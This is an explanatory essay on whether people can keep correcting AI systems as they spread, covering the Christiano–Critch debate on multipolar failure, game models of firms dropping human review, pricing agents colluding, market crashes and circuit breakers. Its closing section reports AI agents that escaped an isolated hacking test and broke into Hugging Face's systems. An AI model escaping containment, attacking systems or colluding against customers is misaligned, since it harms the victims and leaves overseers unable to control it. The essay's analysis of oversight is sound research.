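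Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that helps organisations make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Complex models are harder to test, as hospitals discovered with a sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The example supports caution, but it also shows that a faulty system can reach patients before anyone finds the fault.

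They think there are already many ways to control AI, including audits, continuous monitoring, automatic shutdowns, limits on what a system can access, and designs that let people reverse its actions. They do not want a person to approve every decision, because that person would either approve decisions without checking them or slow the firm down so much that a less careful competitor would win. They accept that competition can defeat this kind of human control, but they expect markets to favour other kinds, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable. They predict that a growing share of human work will be telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

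Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that markets and regulators can correct careless firms. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber neglected safety and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the firms' safety records helped cause these results.

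People who make the optimistic case offer social media as a counterexample themselves. Algorithms that choose what users see may have caused serious social harm, but companies had little commercial reason to fix it, and regulators were slow to act. Researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms do, whereas investigators can usually tell after a car crash whether the vehicle was at fault. So the optimistic case depends partly on whether AI's mistakes will be as easy to trace as the cause of a crash. Gradual disempowerment would be more like social media, because its causes would be spread across many firms and its early effects might look like progress.

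Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen inequality, concentrate power and weaken social trust as people and organisations use it to advance their own interests. They consider these dangers more important than an AI takeover, though unlikely to threaten humanity's survival. They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But even if that prediction is right, culture could still change what people believe their interests to be, as in Kulveit's account.

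Some newer figures also suggest that adoption is slow. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* (2026) cites a global workforce survey by the consultancy PwC, in which 14% of respondents used generative AI every day and 6% used AI agents. The same column reports that technology firms can now fully automate basic coding. An average across all workers can hide rapid change in one industry, and regulators still have to keep up with that industry.

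In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the limits of their argument. Thompson (2026) had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI really is a normal technology. He agreed with them that its effects on jobs would be slow, but thought its unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government action. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that slow adoption was never their defence against misuse, since a criminal can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to change its habits. They rely instead on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover. This would include helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software, and screening orders for synthetic biological material. They do not expect a smooth transition, and recall that 15-year-olds could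 bring down major websites in the early years of the internet, before defences improved.

Another qualification concerns AI that improves itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor said that their framework would hold even then, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. An AI cannot remove the need for a licence or a hospital trial by redesigning its own software. Narayanan was more cautious in his 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and gave self-improving AI as an example of one, although he still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

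Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that regulation could fail if firms adopted AI too quickly for officials to intervene in time. In April 2025 they had seen no such rapid adoption in work with serious consequences. But even if adoption were slow, people might not be able to undo it later. Narayanan and the writer Akash Kapur raised the risk of lock-in for businesses in a July 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*. Other critics think the danger lies in the technology itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) calls for urgent technical progress on alignment, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor believe people can stay in control without a technical breakthrough.

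### When institutions are already weak

Extra time helps only if institutions use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some use it badly. In their 2026 essay, they blame decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures for weakening the American government's ability to act. At the time, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Their 2025 guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

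One argument for optimism is that new technology spreads slowly, as it has in air traffic control. But the slow institutions that delay it would also make it harder for a government to respond when AI caused harm. The argument depends on institutions being slow enough to delay AI and quick enough to adapt to it. One body might manage both, as when a medical regulator refuses to approve a device until the maker has tested it. The bigger problem is that private firms may adopt AI quickly while the agencies that supervise them do not change.

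Weak institutions are a problem for the pessimists' argument too, because Kulveit and colleagues assume that markets and governments broadly serve people today. If many institutions already ignore complaints and leave known problems unsolved, people have less influence to lose before correction fails. An overworked office also has more reason to hand its decisions to AI and fewer staff to check the results. Poor correction would then be both a cause and a consequence of dependence on AI.

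A sceptic could answer that people are blaming AI for an old problem. Companies defied regulators and governments ignored majorities long before they could use AI. To show that AI has made the problem worse, researchers would need to know how well institutions corrected their mistakes before adopting it. Cases such as the ByHeart recall could provide that baseline.

### Six questions that divide the two sides

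1. Does controlling each AI system control the whole economy? Davidson expects the owners of obedient systems to stay in charge. Critch and Kulveit expect people to lose control through the way those systems interact and the institutions they serve.
2. Do faster decisions outrun correction? Slow adoption gives society time to prepare, but a system can make mistakes very quickly once it is in use.
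3. Does unreadable machine reasoning hide errors? Audits and AI advisers help only if people have some way of checking what they report.
4. Do automated systems become too costly to replace? The plan to deal with problems as they appear assumes that people will still be able to afford to remove the systems that cause them.
5. Does human labour restrain institutions? If votes, property and law are enough to keep governments and companies responsive, people can lose their jobs without losing their influence.
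6. Can people agree to stop or slow down in time? Davidson thinks a small number of leaders could manage it with AI's help, while his critics expect rivalry to prevent them.

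## Does controlling each AI system control the whole economy?

In Critch's production web, automated companies end up taking the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make individual AI systems do what their owners want, objected in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Every company in the story has shareholders. If its AI systems serve those shareholders, the company can automate all its work, trade at machine speed and reinvest nearly everything it earns, and the shareholders can still decide what to do with the proceeds. Christiano asked which decision would lead such a company to let its owners starve. The machines in the story keep themselves supplied with electricity and new factories, so a company whose AI systems serve its owners should be able to put as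 much effort into feeding them.

He also asked why the boards have to guess whether their companies are serving people. An AI chief executive that shared the board's goals could tell them. It would also have reason to seek their help, because the coming disaster would be a failure by its own standards too.

### Orders to stop asking

Critch answered by describing how a board might give up its oversight. At first the automated chief executive checks in regularly, and each meeting brings its decisions closer to what the directors want. But the meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the system to act without them. It warns that its decisions will then fit their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead. The system has obeyed every order, but the board has given up its best chance of noticing a mistake. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but the boards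 have no agreement to do so, and Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle.

Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. Small departures can matter even in a system that is 99.99% aligned, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This arithmetic applies only if the departures build on one another and nobody corrects them in between, which he expects once the meetings stop.

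Christiano replied that alignment researchers are trying to prevent exactly this kind of system, one that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want. Someone who takes your property and won't return it when you ask can't defend himself by saying you could have checked on him every day. Christiano is right about the end of the story, where the companies no longer do what any shareholder intends. Critch has a better case about the beginning, because a chief executive that refused to skip the meetings would also be disobeying its board. They have not settled whether a series of reasonable orders could take a company from the beginning to the end.

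Another commenter suggested that this depends on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, competition is the main reason boards stop checking. If it takes a large part of the human effort that went into training the system, the problem is mostly technical. Companies could measure this effort, and it would be useful to know whether it increases as their systems become more capable.

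Christiano also doubted that companies that looked after people would lose to those that didn't. Suppose investors save 99% of their income on average, and one group saves only 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that the group's share of the economy would have fallen by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction saved, the share falls by only about 31%. The economy would take more than 300 years to grow that much at 3% a year, although AI might shorten this considerably.

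Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he thought small advantages could be decisive early on. He imagined two rival countries that both want to preserve human values. In one, a business culture focused only on efficiency grows too gradually to alarm anyone, and it makes the country richer. The other country feels threatened and allows a similar culture to develop, and eventually neither government can suppress it. The technology in this example does what its owners want, but the owners have stopped caring about humanity.

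Christiano asked for a concrete case in which, say, American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate better than their governments do. An American firm that gave its methods to a Chinese rival would lose business, so competition would discourage that kind of cooperation. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. He expected competition to favour the fastest and simplest parts of each company, which would be good at making such deals but less aligned with human survival than the company as a whole. He also thought that groups that all wanted power would cooperate more easily because they shared that aim. Christiano doubted this, because the firms in the story compete for profit and would not give up any of it to help one another.

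The two men disagreed less than their argument suggests. One reader thought the story needed failures of both alignment and cooperation, and would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either. Critch agreed, and his essay had already said people should work on both. They could give each AI system a strong aversion to pushing people aside, reduce the pressure to produce, and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

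A company can also serve its shareholders badly in a more ordinary way. It can raise its share price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives, or by ruining another company whose shares she owns. Neither harm appears in the company's accounts, and both can happen even if its software follows every instruction.

### A game of ten firms

Suppose ten firms use AI agents and have people review the agents' decisions. A firm that drops the review gains 3 because it can work faster. But its unchecked errors spread through shared suppliers and records, so each of the ten firms, including the firm itself, loses 1. A firm therefore gains 2 overall by dropping the review, whatever the others do.

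| Firms that drop review | Result for a firm that keeps it | Result for a firm that drops it | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | −7 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 | −35 |
| 9 | −9 | −6 | −63 |
| 10 | | −7 | −70 |

If all ten firms drop the review, each ends at minus 7, even though every AI system has obeyed its owner. The last firm to keep the review gets minus 9, the worst result in the table, and can improve it to minus 7 by dropping the review too. Better advice alone would not help, because even if an honest AI adviser showed every owner this table, each owner would still do better by dropping the review.

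More generally, let *g* be the gain to a firm that drops the review, *c* the cost to each firm and *n* the number of firms. The firms are in this trap when

*c < g < n × c*

The first half means that a firm gains by dropping the review, and the second half means that the firms together lose. In the example, 3 lies between 1 and 10.

This example shows that obedient systems can produce a result that none of their owners wants, but it is made up, so it can't show that the real economy works this way. The trap disappears if each firm that drops the review costs everyone less than 0.3. At 0.2, for example, all ten firms could drop it and each would end up 1 better off. The trap also disappears if a firm would lose more from its own errors than it would gain by dropping the review, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor expect of poorly controlled AI. Firms would then keep the review without any agreement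 or regulator.

### Promises and penalties

The firms could also escape by signing a binding agreement to keep the review. If all ten sign, each ends at zero, compared with minus 7 if none keep the review. If only four sign, each of them ends at minus 6, which is still better than minus 7. But the six firms outside the agreement each end at minus 3, so each firm would rather stay out while others sign.

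AI agents may be able to make promises that people cannot. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, discuss agents that read one another's source code before acting. They cite Tennenholtz (2004), who showed that such programs can cooperate even if they meet only once. Suppose each of two firms has a review it could drop, and dropping it gains that firm 3 but costs both firms 2. If only one firm drops its review, it nets 1, but if both do, each ends at minus 1. Now suppose each firm hands its decision to a program that keeps the review if the other firm's program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise drops it. Two copies of this program both keep the review, so each firm ends at 0. A firm that submits any other program faces a rival that drops its review, and can do no better than minus 1.

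This works only if each firm can see the other's program and be sure the other is using it. It is hard to apply to today's AI agents because their behavior depends on hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. A simple program could still control an agent from outside, for instance by blocking payments that no person has reviewed.

A regulator could instead charge firms for the harm. In the game of ten firms, a firm that drops the review costs the other nine a total of 9, but any charge above 2 would deter it. If the regulator caught only one offender in five, the charge would have to be above 10. The regulator would also need to know which firms had dropped the review, and a firm that had stopped checking its own decisions might not have the records to show this. Critch supports having companies compete to supply regulation, in the hope that regulation could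 then keep up with the technology.

Firms in different countries may have no regulator in common. One commenter on Critch's essay thought a few governments could still impose a rule, because they control so much of the world economy. In 2021, he put the world total at more than $130 trillion a year, including more than $40 trillion for the United States, its NATO allies and Japan, and more than $14 trillion for China. He thought honest AI advisers would tell these countries' leaders that they were going to die along with everyone else, and he expected that to be enough to make them act.

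Firms that deal with each other repeatedly may not need a contract or a regulator to keep the review in place. Each firm can keep its review as long as the others do, and threaten to drop it if any of them cheats. A firm that cheated would be 2 better off in the first round and 7 worse off in every later round. The threat works only if firms can see what the others are doing. Firms can also use this kind of threat to collude against their customers.

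### Prices that nobody agreed on

Suppose two petrol stations each earn 10 a day at a high price. A station that undercuts the other earns 15 on the first day, but its rival then matches the lower price and both earn 4 a day from then on. If each station expects the other to respond like this, both keep the price high without discussing it.

Pricing software can reach a similar result by itself. Hadfield and Koh report that Calvano and colleagues (2020) and later Fish and colleagues (2024) had independent AI agents set prices against one another over many rounds, and the agents settled on prices above the competitive level. Calvano's team used algorithms that learned by trial and error, and Fish's used language models. The agents acted for separate sellers, but the sellers existed only in the experiments, and the researchers controlled everything and could have stopped the agents at any time.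 The simulated customers could not complain to anyone, so the studies do not show how quickly people would have noticed the overcharging and stopped it.

The agents may learn badly. Abada and Lambin suggest that pricing algorithms stop experimenting too soon to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. When they forced the algorithms to keep experimenting, prices moved towards the competitive level. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found a similar problem among simulated traders in a financial market. A trader sometimes lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck, wrongly learned that aggressive trading did not work and never tried it again. Once all the traders had learned this, they traded cautiously and profited from the lack of competition.

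How to correct high prices set by algorithms depends on what keeps them high. If the algorithms punish rivals, a regulator has to prevent the punishment. If they have stopped experimenting, the owner or a regulator can make them try other prices. Hadfield and Koh want economists to find explanations that don't depend on the details of a particular algorithm, since regulators will have trouble detecting or deterring collusion they don't understand.

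The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations, which began to use pricing algorithms in 2017. Hadfield and Koh cite a study of these stations by Assad and colleagues (2024) as evidence that such algorithms can collude. Drivers could see the prices, but they could not tell whether petrol was expensive because of the software or the cost of oil. The stations had different owners, who could have switched the software off but had little reason to if it was raising their profits.

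Pricing algorithms therefore support only part of Critch's argument. Software can serve each of its owners and still harm everyone who buys from them, so controlling each system does not protect the public. But the owners of pricing algorithms profit, whereas the owners in the production web and the game of ten firms eventually suffer too.

### Agents that bargain and multiply

A negotiator who seems willing to walk away usually gets a better deal, so people have long had reason to send someone less eager to settle than they are. It is hard to find a human negotiator who is exactly stubborn enough, but an owner may be able to choose an AI agent's preferences fairly freely. Hadfield and Koh warn that this freedom could start a race to the bottom.

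Suppose a buyer and a seller use AI agents to negotiate how to divide 100. An agent with orders to refuse anything below 60 does well against one that will take whatever it can get. But if the buyer and seller both give that order and both agents follow it, the agents cannot agree and the whole 100 is lost. In an ordinary sale, the buyer and seller would notice that they had no deal and could easily change their instructions, so people can usually correct this mistake.

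A failure would be harder to correct if the AI agents were conducting a military standoff. One commenter on Critch's essay imagined governments handing such decisions to systems that are loyal but poor at bargaining. The systems advise their leaders to make threats that trigger automatically, and the resulting war moves too fast to stop. A sceptic replied that leaders would be unlikely to give irreversible control to such incompetent systems, and that an AI capable of running a war should be able to forecast the danger. The first commenter answered that leaders might overestimate a system because it had done well at other tasks. The exchange illustrates a limit of alignment as most researchers define it, since a system can pursue its owner's goals and still be bad at achieving them.

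Hadfield and Koh also describe a mathematical model by Ely and Szentes (2023) that resembles the production web. Machines in the model can make either goods for people or more machines. A few "mutants" tend to make more than one copy of themselves. If buyers cannot reliably tell mutants from ordinary machines, prices no longer direct resources to where people want them. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, machines make only machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

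As a made-up example of how quickly this might happen, suppose that every ordinary machine replaces itself once per production cycle, while every mutant makes 1.1 copies on average. Starting from one mutant among a million machines, the mutants would match the ordinary machines in number after about 145 cycles. But if inspectors removed one mutant in ten during each cycle, the mutant population would shrink by 1% per cycle (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99) and slowly die out. Inspection can therefore miss most mutants in each cycle and still work, as long as it removes them faster than they multiply.

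Christiano and Critch could both claim support from this model. The trouble begins with individual machines that don't do what people want, as Christiano would expect. But nearly all the machines work properly at first, and the market lets the faulty ones spread, as Critch would expect. The model is a proof about an imagined economy, and it doesn't show that real machines would vary in this way or that buyers would fail to notice.

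Not every mismatch between people and their agents does harm. Hadfield and Koh mention models in which AI shopping agents' mistakes change what people buy, which forces sellers to lower prices. Customers can then be better off overall, even after accounting for the mistakes.

### When agents make the same mistake

In Hadfield and Koh's account, if each buyer is too small to influence prices and the AI agents err independently in both directions, their mistakes cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. If the agents share a bias, for example towards one online marketplace, prices can reflect that bias instead.

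Imagine 10,000 shopping agents that typically misjudge the value of a product by £10. If their errors are independent, the error in their average judgement will typically be only £10 ÷ √10,000, or 10 pence. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.25, it will be about £5, and adding more agents will hardly reduce it. The general formula for *n* agents is

*typical error of the average = typical error of one agent × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)*

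where *r* is the correlation. Agents built on the same underlying model are likely to share some errors, because they share the same training. An economy with thousands of firms could then behave as if it had only a few decision-makers, even though the firms had separate owners and never communicated.

Shared errors are also harder to notice. People often discover a fault by comparing one firm with another, and an applicant whom one bank wrongly rejects can usually try a different one. If every bank uses the same model, they may all reject her, and their agreement will make the decision look sound. However, a shared fault may be easier to fix, as in the office software example. Using several different models would help people detect errors, but somebody would then have to find and correct the faults in each.

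### What experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 dangers from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers, over three rounds between September and November 2025. One of the dangers was "multi-agent risks", which covered two kinds of problem. Agents' incentives can lead them into conflict or collusion, and the way agents are connected can spread failures, reward harmful behaviour, create security weaknesses or leave agents without the information and trust they need.

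The experts estimated the chance that each danger would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe dangers. Even if governments and companies took practical and affordable precautions, the experts put the chance above 5% for all 24 dangers and above 10% for five. Multi-agent risks were not among those five either, so the experts put their chance at between about 5% and 10%.

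The survey category that most resembles the game of ten firms was "competitive dynamics", in which AI developers or countries race one another and release unsafe systems. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 16.6% if people took no new precautions and at about 7% if they did. That is one of the largest reductions in the survey, which suggests that the experts thought people could do something about competition. But the researchers caution that the highest ratings also had the most room to fall.

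These numbers are opinions, and only 109 of the experts claimed expertise in multi-agent risks. Each expert rated only the dangers they claimed to know about, which may have selected for people who worry about those dangers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The categories also overlap, since a race between companies could cause an accident among their agents. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take the problem seriously, but it doesn't settle whether Christiano or Critch is right.

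The experts also disagreed about whether companies that supply computing power and data should be held responsible for the harm that other people's agents do together. Saeri and colleagues believe that more evidence would not resolve this, because the answer depends on how much blame a person assigns to someone who only made the harm possible. If nobody knows who is responsible for a failure among many agents, each company can wait for another to pay for the repair.

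Hadfield and Koh ask what laws an economy of AI agents would need for the agents to behave well, and whether the legal definition of a firm would have to change. A court can enforce a promise between two agents only if it knows who must keep it. Companies have names, addresses and assets that a court can use, but an agent that can copy itself or move to another computer may have none of these.

### An experiment with many owners

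Hadfield and Koh note that researchers have few tests of how AI agents perform in groups. The pricing simulations also had no real owners. A better experiment would give each of ten teams its own money and AI agents, have the teams trade for several weeks, and let them keep what they earned. Each team could decide how often people reviewed its agents' decisions. The researchers would secretly introduce faults and record how long the teams took to notice each one, trace it, agree on a remedy and carry it out.

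They could then repeat the experiment with more obedient agents, with binding agreements between the teams, with a charge for harming others, and with all the teams using the same underlying model. More obedient agents should remove most of the losses if Christiano is right. If Critch is right, the teams should keep cutting back their reviews until all are worse off, and only an agreement or a charge should stop them.

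A few weeks of trading could not reproduce the dependence that builds up over years, but regulators could run a similar test in a real market. They could require petrol stations in randomly chosen towns to switch off their pricing software for a month and measure how far prices fell, how soon, and whether the stations still had staff who knew how to set prices.

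## Do faster decisions outrun correction?

Even owners who want to correct their AI systems may be too slow to do it. A fast system makes more wrong decisions before anyone stops it, which the harm formula accounts for. Delay can also spoil the correction itself, because people act on old information, and a faster system will have changed more since they last looked.

### Correcting from old information

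Suppose a shop has 100 boxes too many. Each day the manager reads yesterday's stock figures and adjusts the next order to remove half of the surplus they show. Control engineers would write this as

*x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)*

where *x* is the surplus, *t* counts the orders, *k* is the strength of the correction (here 0.5) and *d* is the delay in decision cycles (here one order). The manager overshoots a little, because yesterday's figures include boxes he has already dealt with. The surplus goes from 100 to a shortage of 25, then to a surplus of about 6, and the swings die out.

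The shop then installs software that orders ten times a day, but the stock figures still take a day to arrive, so the delay is now ten ordering cycles. If the software follows the manager's rule, it keeps cutting orders long after the surplus has gone.

| | Orders per day | Delay in orders | Surplus removed per order | What follows a surplus of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 1 | 1 | 50% | Shortage of 25, then surplus of 6 |
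| Software, same rule | 10 | 10 | 50% | Shortage of 475, then surplus of 1,875 |
| Software, gentler rule | 10 | 10 | 5% | Shortage of 6 |

The swings die out only if

*0 < k < 2cos(dπ/(2d+1))*

*k* must be below 1 when the delay is one cycle, and below about 0.15 when it is ten cycles. For long delays the limit is roughly 1.57 divided by the delay, so doubling the delay halves the strongest safe correction.

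Faster ordering doesn't have to make the stock swing. The swings come from applying a whole day's correction ten times a day. In the last row of the table, the software removes only 5% of the surplus per order, which adds up to about as much in a day as the manager removed, and the stock settles in about the same number of days. But even with this gentler rule, the software makes ten times as many decisions as the manager while the stock is still wrong.

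Errors that feed on themselves are harder to control. A share price that has risen too far may attract buyers who expect it to rise further. If the deviation grows by a fraction *g* in each cycle, the equation becomes

*x(t+1) = (1 + g)·x(t) − k·x(t−d)*

and no fixed value of *k* works unless *g* is less than 1/*d*. An error that grows by 20% per cycle is therefore controllable with a delay of one cycle. With a delay of ten cycles it is not, because weak corrections never catch up and strong ones produce growing swings. This is the clearest sense in which faster decisions could outrun correction.

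The model is much simpler than any institution. It tracks a single number, assumes that everyone knows the right target, and lets the shortage grow without limit, whereas a real shop would run out of boxes. It also assumes that people never learn. A manager who kept a list of corrections that had not yet taken effect could allow for them, and so could the software. Automation can also shorten the delay, for example by counting the boxes as they leave. The model describes people steering a system that keeps running. Stopping the system takes much less information than steering it, which is why financial markets rely on automatic halts.

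### The crash of 6 May 2010

The 2010 flash crash began on an afternoon when traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes the afternoon as reconstructed by the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces their summary.

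The company used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of as many contracts, in which the company took price and time into account, had taken more than five hours. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell at great speed, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster.

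Gensler (2010), then chairman of the CFTC, explained in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking* why the program's rule had seemed safe. Investors usually take heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers, so selling a fixed share of the volume should hardly move the price. On 6 May trading was heavy, but very few people wanted to keep what they bought. The program's volume data was therefore a poor guide to how much the market could absorb, even though it was only a minute old.

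By 2:45:28 p.m. the E-mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and buying orders were down to less than 1% of their morning level. A circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity when a measurement crosses a limit, then stopped trading for five seconds. The exchange's computer had detected that the next trades would set off a chain of "stop-loss" orders, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and that the chain could move the index by more than 6 points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then set a new starting price by auction. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 p.m. they had almost returned to their level before the drop.

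The pause worked although nobody had found the cause of the crash, which shows that people can stop harm in a market before they can explain it. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, and according to Gensler it sold slightly more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. The regulators published their full explanation 147 days after the crash.

The high-frequency traders' programs don't seem to have malfunctioned. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every regular E-mini trade during market hours on that day and the three days before it, including which accounts bought and sold. It found that the relationship between price changes and the high-frequency traders' buying and selling stayed the same during the crash. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.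 The finding fits Critch's view that ordinary behaviour by many separate systems can add up to a crisis. The paper is not fully independent of the official account, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC and the regulators drew on an early version of it.

The disruption was worse in individual shares. Many firms' trading systems paused automatically so that staff could assess the situation before continuing. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. Others traded by hand but could cover only some shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold. Each pause was sensible for the individual firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

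After the market closed that day, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator met and cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Shares sold at half their earlier price did not qualify for cancellation.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A market-wide halt does little for a single firm whose own software has gone wrong. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 started up again on the eighth server. The program was supposed to stop buying or selling once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved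 the part that kept count and never retested the rest. The server turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

Knight had several chances to stop this sooner. From about 8:01 a.m. its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw an unusually large position building up in one account. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

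People noticed the harm almost at once but took 45 minutes to end it, while Knight lost an average of more than $10 million a minute. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected the limit to anything that would stop the orders. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. One of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies, so the firm already knew how to build one.

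The case supports both sides of the dispute. The SEC concluded that the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event, as the pessimists argue. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an ordinary, well-understood control would have prevented most of the damage, and that Knight lost its own money by leaving it out.

### When the halts caused the trouble

After the 2010 crash, the SEC introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. By 2015, these breakers paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price stayed at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, they halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds.

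Most of the trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning many of those shares had stopped trading or had not yet opened, so the traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and many stayed away. Some funds fell by more than 20%, much further than the shares they held, and these falls triggered more trading halts.

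Halting one share had removed information that people needed to price another. In the delay model, the circuit breakers had lengthened the delay for everyone who relied on those prices. The exchanges later changed how halted shares reopen. A halt is also a fast automatic decision, and people may need several bad trading days to learn how to set it.

AI could make these safeguards less reliable. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and react the same way in a crisis, making it worse. It also warned that a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make one more likely. The five-second pause in 2010 worked because buyers came back. If every firm's model recommended selling, a pause would only postpone the fall unless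 it lasted long enough for people to overrule the models.

### What a halt needs

Automatic halts suit markets for several reasons. Every E-mini trade took place on one electronic platform, so a single computer could stop all of them. The computer could compare each trade's price with the one before it. Exchanges had the authority to cancel trades afterwards. And hardly anyone suffers if they have to wait five seconds to buy a futures contract.

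Most other social systems lack at least one of these.

| System | Can one body stop it? | Is there a quick measure of error? | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures exchange | Yes | The last price | Often, by cancelling trades |
| Benefits office | Yes | Only a rough one, such as a jump in refusals | Partly, by repaying people |
| Hiring software used by many employers | No | No | Rarely, once someone else has the job |
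| AI agents from many owners on the open internet | No | No | Sometimes, if the victims know what happened |

A benefits office could build something similar. It might suspend its software whenever refusals rose by half in a day, and have clerks decide claims until someone had investigated. This would catch a sudden fault like Knight's, but it would miss software that had been wrongly refusing the same 2% of people since it was installed. If the office had dismissed its clerks, claimants would also get no decisions during the halt.

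Correction is hardest when no single organisation controls all the AI agents involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report commissioned by the Australian government, sort AI agents by how much authority they share. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may agree on shared rules, or the agents may meet on public networks that nobody controls. In the first arrangement, the organisation can switch off every agent. In the other two, failures can arise between organisations, beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls. A stock exchange is an example of the second arrangement, because its members have accepted rules that let it stop them all, whereas firms whose AI agents deal with one another on the open internet have accepted no such rules.

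### Correction times in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, for example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The AI company OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was meant to be isolated, and agents running on those models escaped. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and The Record's news story *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

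| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity; staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal system and takes it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
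| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

Correction took 12 days if the error began when the agents reached the internet on 8 July, and 23 days if it began no later than the first alert. The agents moved much faster, going from a first foothold at Hugging Face to control of several groups of its computers in under 13 hours, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

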